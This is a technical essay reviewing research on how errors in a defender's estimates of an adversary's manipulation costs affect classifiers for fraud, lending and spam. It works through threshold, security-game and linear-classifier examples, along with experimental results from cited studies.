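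A bound that is safe today can also become unsafe, partly because of what the defender does. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives an example from university admissions. When US colleges made admission tests optional during the pandemic, demand for test preparation fell and so did its price, while applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. A college that brought the tests back might then face applicants who could raise their scores more cheaply than before. In the paper's model, the classifier chosen in one period determines the range of possible costs in the next. In simulations, a classifier that took this into account did slightly worse at first but better overall, partly because it changed future costs in a way that made gaming harder. For a fraud team, this implies that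 a low value has to cover prices after deployment as well as those on the day of the evaluation.

The proof compares the worst attacks in two sets, but an evaluation finds only the attacks its search algorithm can reach. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran several algorithms against the same models, with the same limits on what the adversary could change. One model for detecting phishing links was 93.6% accurate without an attack, 91.9% under an older algorithm and 10.9% under a new one. For a credit-scoring model, the figures were 68.3%, 68.3% and 0.2%. The new algorithm adapts the size of its steps, starts from more than one point and repairs records that break the rules of the data.

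Even the new algorithm, used alone, had no effect on any of five models that detect botnet traffic. Combining it with a slower genetic algorithm, which breeds successive generations of candidate attacks, lowered accuracy by up to a further 96.1 points across the experiments. An evaluator who used only the new algorithm would have reported excellent robustness, and setting the adversary's costs lower would not have revealed the problem.

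*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) shows that an attack designed for images can produce invalid records when applied to tabular data. The reported error is too high if the evaluator counts these records as successful evasions. Simonetto and colleagues count them as failures, but then an attack that produces mostly invalid records will make a weak model look strong. The evaluator should therefore report how many attempts ended in invalid records, and also try a search that avoids them.

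### When honest people respond too

The proof also assumes that only malicious parties change their inputs. In strategic classification, honest people change theirs too, so caution can backfire.

Consider a lender that wants to accept applicants who would repay and reject those who would default. Applicants get in if any change they can feasibly make leads to acceptance. Lower costs make more changes feasible, so the lender wrongly accepts more defaulters and wrongly rejects fewer repayers. A lender that underestimates these costs will therefore overestimate how many defaulters it will accept and underestimate how many repayers it will reject. Its estimate of total errors can be too high or too low.

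Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld explain why a deliberately low guess at the costs can fail. When a lender's classifier wrongly rejects someone, that person may be able to correct the mistake by changing their features. But a lender who guesses too low expects applicants to change more than they will, and so sets a standard that the person can't reach.

A slightly modified version of the earlier example shows this. Defaulters' scores follow N(0,1), repayers' scores follow N(3,1), and the lender accepts anyone who scores at least t. All applicants can now raise their scores by up to s. If the lender knows s, it can add s to the original threshold of 1.5 and keep the error at 6.7% for any s.

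Suppose instead that the lender assumes s is 1.5 when it is really 0.5. The threshold is then 3.0 when it should be 2.0. A repayer who starts with a score of 1.8 can reach 2.3, which would pass the correct threshold but not this one. The lender rejects 30.9% of repayers instead of 6.7%, and accepts 0.6% of defaulters. The overall error is 15.7%, although the lender's cautious evaluation predicted 6.7%. The reporting error and the regret are both about 9 points. Assuming 0.5 when the truth is 1.5 gives the same overall error, but mostly from accepting defaulters rather than rejecting repayers, so neither mistake is safe. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's theorems on wrong relative costs show that the damage can be far greater with many features.

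The lender can still get a valid upper bound by applying the containment argument to each group separately, with low costs for defaulters and high costs for repayers. If s could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, the lender evaluates defaulters at 1.5 and repayers at 0.5. The bound is lowest, at 15.9%, when the threshold is 2.5. The actual error at that threshold is only 9.1% if s is 0.5 for everyone or 1.5 for everyone. The bound is higher because it also covers the case where defaulters can move further than repayers, which may be realistic if some defaulters are professionals.

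Error rates also leave out social burden, the effort or money that deserving people must spend to be accepted. The usual model assumes highly capable applicants, who know the classifier perfectly and respond in the way that is best for them. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove that a classifier optimised for such applicants imposes the highest social burden within a broad class of models of behaviour.

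The problem also occurs outside lending. Companies reword their newsletters to avoid spam filters, and sellers on online marketplaces adjust their listings to avoid being mistaken for fraudsters. An evaluator should check whether legitimate users adapt to the classifier before relying on a low cost estimate.

### Sudden failure near indifference

When the adversary seeks profit, a small error in the estimated costs can change the results abruptly, whereas in the threshold examples it changed them only slightly. Suppose that every fraud brings in $10 and the defender believes that evasion costs $10.50. Each attack would lose $0.50, so the evaluation predicts no evasion. If $10.50 is a 10% overestimate, the true cost is about $9.55, so each attack earns about $0.45 and every fraud is worth attempting. The prediction becomes wrong once the overestimate exceeds 5%, because the true cost is then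 below $10.

The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to its importance. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) similarly argues that two estimates of what attackers value can have the same average error but lead to very different results for the defender.

The jump is smaller when attacks differ in how much they gain. If the gains are spread evenly between $5 and $15, lowering the cost from $10.50 to $9.55 raises the share of profitable attacks from 45% to about 55%. People also respond less precisely than the model implies. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that if borrowers responded perfectly to a credit-score cutoff, scores would be missing just below the cutoff and bunched at it. Data from 2003, when 620 was a common cutoff, show no such bunching. But New York exam scores did bunch at the pass mark when teachers who knew the mark could adjust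 their own students' grades. A fraud group that automatically tests a bank's detector is probably more like the teachers than the borrowers.

A defender who wants fewer false alarms may raise a detector's threshold until evasion is only just unprofitable. The adversary is then almost indifferent about evading, so a small error in the cost estimate can determine whether evasion is profitable.

Researchers have studied this problem closely in security games, where a defender divides guards or other resources among several targets and an attacker observes the arrangement before choosing one. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, explain that several targets usually end up equally attractive to the attacker, because the defender could better protect a clear favourite by moving resources to it from the others. The standard solution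 assumes that the attacker settles such ties in the defender's favour.

In one of their examples, a defender has enough resources to protect two targets completely. The attacker gets 1 from attacking an unprotected target and 0 from attacking a protected one. The defender prefers an attack on the first target, which gives the defender 3 if the target is protected and 2 if not. An attack on the second gives the defender 1 if it is protected and 0 if not. When both are fully protected, the attacker is indifferent between them, and the standard solution assumes an attack on the first, which gives the defender 3. If the second target is worth 0.01 more to the attacker than the defender believed, the attacker chooses it and the defender gets 1 instead.

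The defender can avoid this loss by giving up very little. If the defender protects the first target 98% of the time, attacking it is worth 0.02 to the attacker, which is more than the 0.01 from attacking the second. The defender then gets 2.98.

This fragility is typical of games in which the defender does best by randomising. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that for almost all payoffs, if the defender's best strategy involves randomising, the attacker has another response that is equally good for the attacker but worse for the defender. Zero-sum games are the exception because one side's gain is the other's loss, so responses that are equally good for the attacker are also equally good for the defender.

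Fraud isn't zero-sum, because the money a fraudster spends on evasion doesn't go to the bank. Suppose a fraudster can push through a $60 payment at a cost of $9 or a $200 payment at an estimated cost of $150. The profits are $51 and $50, so the bank expects to lose $60. If the larger evasion actually costs $148, its profit is $52, so the fraudster prefers it and the bank loses $200. An error of less than 2% in one cost has made the loss more than three times what the bank expected. The bank would have avoided the surprise by planning for the most damaging profitable attack, as in the containment proof, instead of predicting which one the fraudster would prefer.

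Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, measured the effect in a simulated computer network whose defender uses decoys to mislead attackers. In one version, the standard solution left nine targets tied, and the defender expected a payoff of −63.1 but got about −80 against attackers who sometimes made mistakes. In another version, five targets were tied, but the gap was only half a point because the defender's payoffs for those five were nearly equal. Planning for an imperfect attacker did better in all 144 combinations of assumed and actual precision that they tested. It did 0.12 to 0.24 points worse against some attackers who nearly always chose the best target.

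Mutzari and colleagues also replace the perfectly precise attacker with one whose probability of choosing each target changes smoothly with its value. They prove that a small error in the payoffs then changes the defender's result by at most a constant times the error, but the constant can be large. In the fraud example, suppose the probability of an attack is 1/(1 + e^(−profit/τ)), where τ measures how imprecise the fraudster is. If τ is $1, correcting the cost from $10.50 to $9.55 raises the probability from 38% to 61%. If τ is $0.10, the same correction raises it from under 1% to 99%, which is almost as abrupt as before. Assuming a smooth response therefore helps only if real adversaries are imprecise enough to respond gradually.

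A defender can use a safety margin without knowing how precise the cost estimates are. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) let the attacker choose any response within δ of its best one, and assume it chooses the one that is worst for the defender. They show that, under a mild condition on the game, planning this way lowers the defender's payoff only by an amount proportional to δ when δ is small. A classifier evaluation can do the equivalent by giving the profit-seeking adversary a negative margin m, which adds attacks that appear to lose a little money to the results. If m is −$1, for example, the evaluation counts an attack that appears to lose $0.50.

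The defender can use the ranges for the cost and the gain to set the margin. If the estimated cost might be 10% above the true cost, an attack with a gain of $10 is reliably unprofitable only when its estimated cost exceeds $11. If the gain might also be as high as $12, the estimated cost has to exceed $13.20.

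## Errors in the relative prices of features

In the previous section's threshold examples, every point of score had the same price. A real classifier combines many features, and the adversary changes the ones that move the score at the lowest price per point. A defender who estimates the general level of prices correctly can therefore still go wrong by misjudging the price of one feature relative to another. For linear classifiers, an exact formula gives the size of this effect.

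### The largest score change a budget can buy

A linear classifier accepts an input if its score, the weighted sum of the features, reaches a threshold. If β is the list of weights and δ = x' − x is the adversary's change to the input, the score rises by β·δ = β₁δ₁ + β₂δ₂ + …. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld work out the largest possible increase for the cost function introduced earlier, c(x, x') = φ(‖Σ^½ δ‖). In the simplest case, the cost matrix Σ is diagonal and its i-th diagonal entry is pᵢ², where pᵢ is the price of moving feature i by one unit. The budget limits the total move, ‖Σ^½ δ‖, to at most u*. If φ(r) = r, then u* is the budget itself. If φ(r) = ln(1 + r), a budget of 2 gives a u* of about 6.4.

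The derivation takes three steps:

1. The adversary maximises β·δ subject to ‖Σ^½ δ‖ ≤ u*.
2. Let v = Σ^½ δ, which is the same change measured by what it costs. Then δ = Σ^−½ v, and the score rises by (Σ^−½ β)·v. In the simplest case, this divides every weight by its price.
3. The largest value of w·v over all v with a norm of 1 is called the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*. Since the adversary can afford any v with a norm of up to u*, the largest increase is

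reach = u* × ‖Σ^−½ β‖\*.

The reach is large when the adversary can change a heavily weighted feature at low cost. The function φ affects the reach only through u*, so choosing the wrong φ has the same effect as getting the budget wrong.

In the weighted L1 case, the total is the sum of pᵢ|δᵢ|, as when a fraudster pays for each change separately. The formula becomes

reach = u* × the largest |βᵢ| / pᵢ.

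As in Lowd and Meek's analysis, the adversary spends its whole budget on the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan's *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) shows that with a budget of 1, this effectively lowers the classifier's threshold by that ratio. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) gives each feature one price for increases and another for decreases, so the ratio should use the price of whichever direction raises the score.

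In the quadratic case, the total is the square root of δᵀΣδ, which for a diagonal matrix is √(p₁²δ₁² + p₂²δ₂² + …). Spreading a change over several features now costs less than making one large change, and

reach = u* × √((β₁/p₁)² + (β₂/p₂)² + …).

A 1% error in the price pᵢ changes this reach by roughly 1% times feature i's share of the sum under the root. If that share is 90%, the reach changes by about 0.9%.

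*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) uses a quadratic cost without the root or a fixed budget. Changing behaviour by δ costs ½δᵀCδ, where C is the cost matrix, and people keep changing until a further step is no longer worth its cost. They stop at δ = C⁻¹β, which raises the score by βᵀC⁻¹β. This gain is the square of the dual norm, so it is even more sensitive to a wrong price.

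The cost matrix can also have off-diagonal entries. As Alhanouti and colleagues explain, these describe how changing one feature affects the cost of changing another. Suppose that account age and posting history each have a weight of 1 and a price of 1, but buying an old account improves both, so the off-diagonal entries are −0.9. Raising both features by one unit then costs √0.2, or about 0.45, instead of √2, or about 1.41. The reach of each unit of budget is 4.5 instead of 1.4. A defender who has both individual prices exactly right but ignores the interaction will underestimate the reach by a factor of more than three. (The smallest eigenvalue of Σ measures the cost of the cheapest direction, which may be a combination of features like this one.)

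### Data on which any error is ruinous

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove two theorems about a defender who trains against the wrong cost matrix. The setting is strategic classification, where both good and bad applicants change their features to be accepted.

Theorem 3.1 takes any two cost functions, c₁ and c₂, with different cost matrices, and any share q between 0 and ½. It states that there is a population for which:

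- one classifier makes no errors when people face c₁, and a different one makes no errors when they face c₂;
- every classifier that is perfect under c₁ has an error rate of q under c₂, and every classifier that is perfect under c₂ has an error rate of 1 − q under c₁.

(The paper's main text misprints the last c₁ as c₂, but the proof makes the meaning clear.)

An invented example shows how the proof works. Suppose every good applicant starts with a score of 0.1 and every bad one with −0.1, and applicants can raise their scores by 3.0 under c₁ and by 2.7 under c₂. Under c₁, good applicants can reach 3.1 and bad ones 2.9, so a threshold of 3.0 separates them perfectly. Under c₂ they can reach only 2.8 and 2.6, so the same threshold rejects every good applicant. The threshold that is perfect under c₂, 2.7, accepts every bad applicant under c₁. If half the applicants are good, using the threshold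 for the wrong cost function gives an error rate of 50% in either case.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld do the same for any pair of cost matrices. They find weights for which the two matrices give different reaches, then place the two classes closer together than the difference between those reaches. They also spread each class over a whole plane, so that only a classifier with those weights can be perfect.

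The theorem rules out any guarantee that holds for all data, but it doesn't predict how a classifier will do on a particular dataset. The smaller the error in the reach, the closer together the classes have to be for the construction to work. In the example, the reach is wrong by 0.3 and the classes are 0.2 apart. If the classes were more than 0.3 apart, some threshold would be perfect under both cost functions. But Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that the population needn't match their construction exactly, because the damage fades gradually as the data move away from it.

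### Two normally distributed classes

Theorem 3.2 uses more ordinary data. Good and bad applicants are equally common, and their features are normally distributed around μ₀ and −μ₀, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The true cost matrix is Σ, and the defender chooses the best classifier for an assumed matrix Σ̂. The regret is then

Φ(‖μ₀‖/σ) − ½[Φ((‖μ₀‖ − Δ)/σ) + Φ((‖μ₀‖ + Δ)/σ)],

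where

Δ = u* × | ‖Σ̂^−½ μ₀‖\* − ‖Σ^−½ μ₀‖\* | / ‖μ₀‖.

As before, Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. ‖μ₀‖ is the ordinary length of μ₀, or half the distance between the class means. (The main text omits the hat from Σ̂, which would make Δ zero, but the appendix includes it.)

The best weights are proportional to μ₀ whatever the costs are. Since everyone can gain the same number of points, the defender can cancel out the manipulation by raising the threshold by the reach. A wrong cost matrix therefore leaves the weights correct but misplaces the threshold by Δ.

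Take two features with μ₀ = (√2, √2), so that ‖μ₀‖ = 2, and let σ = 1 and u* = 1. The true cost matrix is diag(1, 0.04), which in the quadratic case means prices of 1 and 0.20. The defender believes that the second feature costs 0.40, so the assumed matrix is diag(1, 0.16). Then:

- the true dual norm is √(2/1 + 2/0.04) = √52 ≈ 7.21;
- the assumed dual norm is √(2/1 + 2/0.16) = √14.5 ≈ 3.81;
- Δ = (7.21 − 3.81) / 2 ≈ 1.70;
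- regret = Φ(2) − ½[Φ(0.30) + Φ(3.70)] ≈ 0.169.

Getting one feature's price wrong by a factor of two raises the overall error from 2.3% to 19.1%. With weights scaled to a length of 1, the defender sets the threshold at 1.90 when it should be 3.61, and the classifier accepts 38% of bad applicants instead of 2%.

Now suppose the defender prices the cheap feature correctly but assumes twice the true price for the expensive one, so the assumed matrix is diag(4, 0.04). The assumed dual norm is √50.5 ≈ 7.11, Δ is about 0.05, and the regret is 0.015 percentage points, less than a thousandth of the regret from the same proportional error in the cheap feature.

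The gap is so large for two reasons. The cheap feature accounts for 50 of the 52 under the root, so the expensive feature's price hardly affects the reach. The regret also grows with the square of Δ when Δ is small, so a slightly wrong threshold adds almost no regret.

Underestimating the price of the cheap feature is even worse than overestimating it. If the defender thinks the feature costs 0.10, the threshold rises to 7.11, the classifier rejects 93% of good applicants, and the regret is 44 points. The reach depends on the reciprocal of the price, so doubling a low price cuts the reach by about half, whereas halving it nearly doubles the reach.

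Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld describe the same effect in terms of eigenvalues. When the classes are well separated, misestimating the smallest eigenvalue can add about 25 points of classification error, even if the mistake is only about as large as the product of the true eigenvalue, the assumed eigenvalue and ‖μ₀‖. If both eigenvalues are around 0.01, their product is 0.0001. In their illustrations, the regret also approaches 50 points as the number of features grows, even though the defender misjudges every eigenvalue by the same proportion. Each added feature is easier for the adversary to change than the last, so the adversary's reach and the defender's error in estimating it both keep growing.

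### Weights limit the damage

The defender in Theorem 3.2 relies only on the threshold to counter manipulation and keeps full weight on the cheap feature. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approach is fragile. It studies formulas that set payments to insurers by predicting patients' healthcare costs. Insurers can raise these payments by reporting extra diagnoses. The predictor is a linear regression, so the paper measures squared error rather than misclassification.

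In one of their examples, a single feature has a weight of 1, and manipulation inflates the prediction by between 0.5 and 2.5. Subtracting the midpoint, 1.5, leaves an extra squared error of up to 1. Halving the weight and subtracting nothing reduces the worst case to 0.64, but makes the predictor less accurate when there is no manipulation. The inflation depends on the square of the weight, so a smaller weight reduces both the inflation and the uncertainty about its size.

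In another example, a second feature closely tracks the first and has a known manipulation cost. Dropping the uncertain feature and using the second with a reduced weight lowers the worst case to 0.17. Kaur and colleagues prove that cost errors involving only dropped features do not affect the predictor's error. But dropping a feature loses information, so it works best when a good substitute is available.

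Real features can differ enough in price for these errors to matter. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, paid smartphone users in Kenya to change particular behaviours and measured how they responded. The estimated cost coefficients, in cents per action squared, ranged from 0.03 for sending a text to 184 billion for spending more time near the research office. The largest figures probably mean only that people didn't respond to the payment.

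They also estimated the costs from people's answers to hypothetical questions, and these estimates were least accurate for the behaviours with the lowest costs. The coefficient for sending a text was 3.8 based on the answers but 0.035 based on the experiment, an overestimate of more than 100 times. For calls with people outside the user's contacts, it was 5.9 based on the answers and 1.9 based on the experiment. The people surveyed could apparently tell that all these actions had fairly low costs, but not which had almost none.

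These errors did much less damage than Theorem 3.2 might suggest. One rule, whose details were public, predicted income from phone use. According to the researchers' model of behaviour, its typical error was $3.88 if it ignored manipulation, $3.64 if it used the survey costs and $3.59 if it used the experimental ones. Using the survey costs therefore achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement. It achieved none in a similar rule for predicting intelligence, where the possible improvement was only about a cent. The losses may have been small partly because these rules could change their weights as well as their intercepts.

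### Cheap changes that can be made only once

The formula for the reach assumes that the adversary can keep gaining by moving a cheap feature until the budget runs out, but many features in fraud detection don't work this way. A fraudster who disguises a device gains whatever points the new device type is worth, and disguising it again gains nothing. With a budget of $10, whether the disguise costs $0.10 or $0.20 therefore makes no difference. The price of a payment card can matter a great deal, as in the example of the two fraud detectors, because the fraudster can afford a card at $8 but not at $20.

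For changes that the adversary can make only once, the critical prices are therefore those where an error could alter whether a useful combination of changes fits within the budget. These will often be the highest prices. The dual norm is a better guide for features such as follower counts or word frequencies, which can change a lot through small steps. Even these features have limits, and Hu and colleagues find that keeping features between 0 and 1 can put a kink in the boundary of the best classifier.

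The formula is also exact only for linear classifiers. In a neural network or a set of decision trees, the effect of changing a feature depends on the values of the others, so the same change may help one adversary a lot and another not at all. The defender then has to search for evasions under each set of prices.

The theorems assume that everyone faces the same costs. Hu and colleagues study two groups, one of which can make the same changes at lower cost. They show that a defender who knows both groups' costs will generally still have to accept some unqualified members of the lower-cost group, reject some qualified members of the other, or both. A single cost matrix is wrong for at least one of the groups, however well it estimates the average costs.

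### When only the adversary moves

In Theorem 3.2, raising the threshold cancels out the manipulation because good and bad applicants gain the same number of points. In security problems, usually only the attackers manipulate their inputs. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) points out, for example, that spammers try to make spam look legitimate and never the reverse. If legitimate inputs stay where they are, manipulation narrows the gap between the classes, and no threshold can restore it, so the defender has to change the weights.

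For normally distributed classes like those above, let w be a list of weights scaled to a length of 1. With the best threshold for those weights, the error is

Φ(−[w·μ₀ − ½ u* ‖Σ^−½ w‖\*] / σ).

The first term in the square brackets is half the original gap between the average scores, and the second is half the reach. In the example, the equal weights that were best when everyone moved now give a difference of 2 − 1.80 = 0.20 and an error of 42%. The best weights are about 0.99 on the expensive feature and 0.12 on the cheap one, which give a difference of 0.99 and an error of 16%.

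Research on adversarial robustness has reached similar results for normally distributed data. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), the adversary can shift every feature by up to a fixed amount. The best linear classifier therefore reduces each feature's weight, and ignores any feature for which the shift could close the gap between the class means. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) proves that for two normally distributed classes, no other kind of classifier can do better than the best linear one. In these studies the adversary can attack both classes, but for a linear classifier, moving one class by the maximum shift narrows the gap as much as moving each class by half that amount.

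The table compares the regret from four errors in the assumed prices. The true prices are still 1 and 0.20. In each case the defender chooses the best linear classifier for the assumed prices.

| Mistake | Regret if everyone moves | Regret if only the adversary moves |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap feature priced at 0.40 | 16.9 points | 8.7 points |
| Cheap feature priced at 0.10 | 44.4 points | 1.1 points |
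| Expensive feature priced at 2 | 0.015 points | 1.0 point |
| Expensive feature priced at 0.50 | 0.22 points | 2.8 points |

Overestimating the price of the cheap feature is the worst of the four mistakes when only the adversary moves. It leads the defender to give that feature a weight of 0.41 instead of 0.12, which the adversary exploits. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in simulations with two features, one that causes the outcome and one that is only correlated with it. When the correlated feature was much cheaper to change, a classifier that relied on it did significantly worse than one that relied on the causal feature. When the causal feature was much cheaper to change, the classifier that relied on it did only slightly worse than the other.

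Setting the cheap feature's price too low now loses the defender 1.1 points rather than 44.4. The defender gives up some useful information from that feature but doesn't reject legitimate inputs for failing to move, which was the danger of cautious guesses when honest people respond.

Errors in the price of the expensive feature, by contrast, do more damage than before. Setting it too low loses 2.8 points, more than the same mistake with the cheap feature. The best classifier already has most of its weight on the expensive feature, which now accounts for 73% of the sum that determines the reach. To decide which prices to research first, a defender should therefore calculate βᵢ/pᵢ with the weights of the classifier under consideration, and recalculate it after retraining.

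Which people change their features also affects how hard it is to find the best classifier. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) studies a general model in which people can differ both in the outcome they want and in their costs of changing features. It shows that the general problem is NP-hard, but that an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers exists when the problem is adversarial enough, though this algorithm requires a known cost function.

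## Experiments in which the defender assumed the wrong cost model

To measure how much a wrong cost model harms real classifiers, researchers train a classifier against one simulated adversary and attack it with another. Some defences worked well against an adversary they weren't designed for, but at least one was hardly better than no defence.

### The wrong budget

In 2023, Kireev and colleagues ran such tests on the card payment and home loan data described earlier. They trained several copies of TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, each for a different assumed budget. They then attacked every copy with simulated adversaries that had a range of budgets. Each adversary made one change at a time, choosing the one that moved the classifier's score furthest per dollar.

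When the defender trained for a high enough budget, adversaries could profit only by spending more than that budget. But when the defender trained for a budget of $10 and the adversary had $1,000, the adversary made a high profit. On the home-loan schedule, $10 pays for a new phone detail, while $1,000 pays for a forged diploma or ten temporary changes such as transferring ownership of a car.

The table shows what each assumed budget did to clean accuracy.

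| Card payments: assumed budget | Clean accuracy | Home loans: assumed budget | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | No defence | 68% |
| $1 | 73% | $10 | 68% |
| $3 | 72% | $100 | 67% |
| $10 | 69% | $300 | 67% |
| $30 | 66% | $1,000 | 67% |
| | | $4,000 | 63% |
| Changeable features blanked out | 68.5% | Changeable features blanked out | 55.6% |

(The paper's separate table of baselines puts the undefended payments classifier at 75.5%, the figure given earlier.)

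For home loans, underestimating the adversary's budget was a serious mistake. The defender could have avoided it by preparing for a budget of $1,000 instead of $10, which would have lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

The payments results are different because the prices come in steps. A new device and email domain cost $0.30 together and a new card costs $20, so an adversary can buy the same changes with $1, $3 or $10. Yet training for $10 instead of $1 lowered accuracy from 73% to 69%, probably because the fast approximation used in training allows fractional changes. A $10 budget then covers half a new card, which no fraudster can buy. A defender could have trained for $0.30 and still covered everything a real adversary could do with $10. The larger budget might still help if training is imperfect, but the defender should check that it does before accepting the lower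 accuracy.

Kireev and colleagues also compared each defence with blanking out the features the adversary can change, so that the listed changes have no effect. The payments classifier trained for $30 fails this comparison, since it is less accurate than the blanked-out version and can still be evaded. All the home-loan classifiers pass it, because blanking out 28 of the 33 features leaves a classifier only slightly better than guessing.

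### The wrong objective

Kireev and colleagues also trained classifiers against profit-seeking adversaries and attacked them with cost-bounded ones, and vice versa.

Training against a profit-seeking adversary helped against a cost-bounded one on both datasets, with a larger effect for home loans. Even a classifier trained only against applicants who wanted a profit of at least $1 million reduced attack success by 40%, and its accuracy stayed at 68%.

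The reverse, training for a fixed budget when the adversary seeks profit, was less successful. On the payments data, it reduced the adversaries' success, and more so for higher budgets, though at $30 the defender would have done better to blank out the features. On the home-loan data it barely helped, and the average attack profit against the classifier trained for $4,000 was higher than with no defence.

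The price schedule suggests why. Apart from raising income or credit scores, an applicant can make every change on the list for about $4,340 in total. Successful attacks on undefended home-loan classifiers earned an average of $400,000 to $600,000. An applicant who wants a profit of $300,000 from a $600,000 loan can spend up to $300,000, which pays for all those changes and 29 operations on a credit score. A defender who trained against attackers with a $4,000 budget has therefore underestimated the budget by a factor of 75 and also assumed the wrong objective. For card payments, every change on the list costs $20.30 in total, so a fraudster with more to gain has nothing else to spend money on.

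The rise in attack profit may not mean that the lender loses more, because Kireev and colleagues average the profit over successful attacks only. Suppose that 80 of 100 attacks succeed against an undefended classifier and earn an average of $450,000, for a total of $36 million. If a defence stops mainly the smaller attacks, 60 might succeed with an average of $520,000. The average would be higher, but the total would fall to $31.2 million. An evaluator should also report the total, since it determines the lender's loss.

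Kireev and colleagues recommend that a defender who doesn't know the adversary's objective train against a profit-seeking one. At the same clean accuracy, this left profit-seeking adversaries with less profit than training for a fixed budget did. Neither method was consistently better against cost-bounded adversaries. But the recommendation depends on reasonable estimates of the gains, and preparing for modest profits can lower accuracy. The home-loan classifier trained for a margin of $300,000 was only 57% accurate, compared with 68% for the one trained for $1 million.

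A further test on the payments data allowed the fraudster to change the gain, which the defenders had assumed in training was fixed. Raising the transaction amount by $1 added $1 to both the gain and the cost, so the fraudster could in effect change the amount for free to confuse the classifier. Training against a profit-seeking adversary still beat having no defence, but stronger training no longer reliably gave more protection, and some classifiers trained for large margins were more robust than those trained for small ones. According to the paper's main text, dropping the fixed-gain assumption doesn't significantly affect the results. This is true of the undefended classifiers and those trained for a fixed budget, but a defender who had chosen a small margin to be safe might have lost accuracy without gaining robustness.

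### The wrong form of cost function

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, tested what happens when the defender gets the form of the cost function wrong. They trained spam filters on emails from the energy company Enron, using a method that repeats four steps:

1. Train a filter on the current set of emails.
2. For each spam email, search for the altered version that best balances looking legitimate against the cost of the changes.
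3. Add any new altered versions to the training set, labelled as spam.
4. Go back to step 1, and stop when the search finds nothing new, usually after 5 to 20 rounds.

The defender assumed that altering an email costs

exp(λ√(d² + 1)),

where d is the distance between the original and the altered email, and λ determines how strongly the cost discourages changes. In one test, the spammer's true cost was quadratic in distance. In another it was "equivalence-based", which makes it cheap to swap a word for a substitute. The paper plots the performance of ordinary and retrained filters for a range of λ, without stating the values in the text. Li and colleagues conclude that retraining still protected the filter when the defender had assumed the wrong function.

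The first of these tests involves only a mild error in the cost model. The filters recorded only whether each word was present, so d² is the number of words changed, and both the exponential and the quadratic cost depend only on that number. Against a linear filter, a spammer who changes ten words will choose the same ten under either function, and only the stopping point differs. The mistake is therefore equivalent to a wrong budget, like the wrong φ in the previous section. Retraining also keeps the altered emails from every round, which may help the filter handle spammers who stop sooner or later than expected.

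The equivalence-based test is harder because it changes the cost of some alterations relative to others. Even so, success on one collection of emails doesn't show that retraining can withstand errors as large as those in the Kenyan phone study, where people's survey answers overstated the cost of one behaviour more than a hundredfold.

Li and colleagues prove that when retraining stops, the filter's loss on the enlarged training set is an upper bound on the lowest loss any filter could achieve against the assumed spammer. They point out that this guarantee no longer applies if real attackers find better evasions than the simulated attacker does.

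### The wrong relative prices

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2021) compares classifiers trained with different relative costs for the attacker's changes. The classifiers detect spam links on Twitter from 25 features of the account and the chain of redirects behind each link. The researchers used about 296,000 links for training and 127,000 for testing. They sorted the attacker's possible changes into four categories, from negligible to high cost. Removing hashtags from a tweet has a negligible cost, while renting more of the specialist servers that host malicious pages has a high one.

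The experiments compared 22 classifiers. Nineteen "cost-aware" ones, named M1 to M19, were trained against a simulated adversary that could move low-cost features further than high-cost ones. They formed four groups, each with its own schedule of relative costs. The other three were trained against an adversary that could move every feature equally far, by up to 3%, 5% or 10% of its range. An exact solver then found the minimum cost of evading each classifier under each of the four schedules. A cost of 0.1 is equivalent to moving one feature of negligible cost by a tenth of its range.

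| Classifier | Accuracy | False positives | Average evasion cost: schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Schedule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Uniform, 3% | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| Uniform, 5% | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 | 0.109 | 0.089 | 0.085 |
| Uniform, 10% | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 | 0.133 | 0.111 | 0.099 |
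| M6, trained for schedule 2 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| M13, trained for schedule 3 | 94.5% | 5.9% | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| M19, trained for schedule 4 | 96.5% | 4.8% | 0.054 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

The paper emphasises that M6 beats the uniform 3% classifier on every measure, which is a good argument for cost-aware training when the defender needs high accuracy. But the uniform 5% and 10% classifiers cost more to evade than any of the 19 cost-aware ones under all four schedules. The uniform 5% classifier has almost the same accuracy as M13 and costs 15–22% more to evade, but its false positive rate is higher. Ignoring the differences in price therefore led to more false alarms, but not to a weak classifier.

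The uniform and cost-aware classifiers were also trained with different algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cost model. In a separate test where both algorithms assumed uniform limits, the paper's own algorithm produced classifiers that were on average 1.25 times as hard to evade. The difference in algorithms may therefore account for some of M6's advantage over the uniform 3% classifier.

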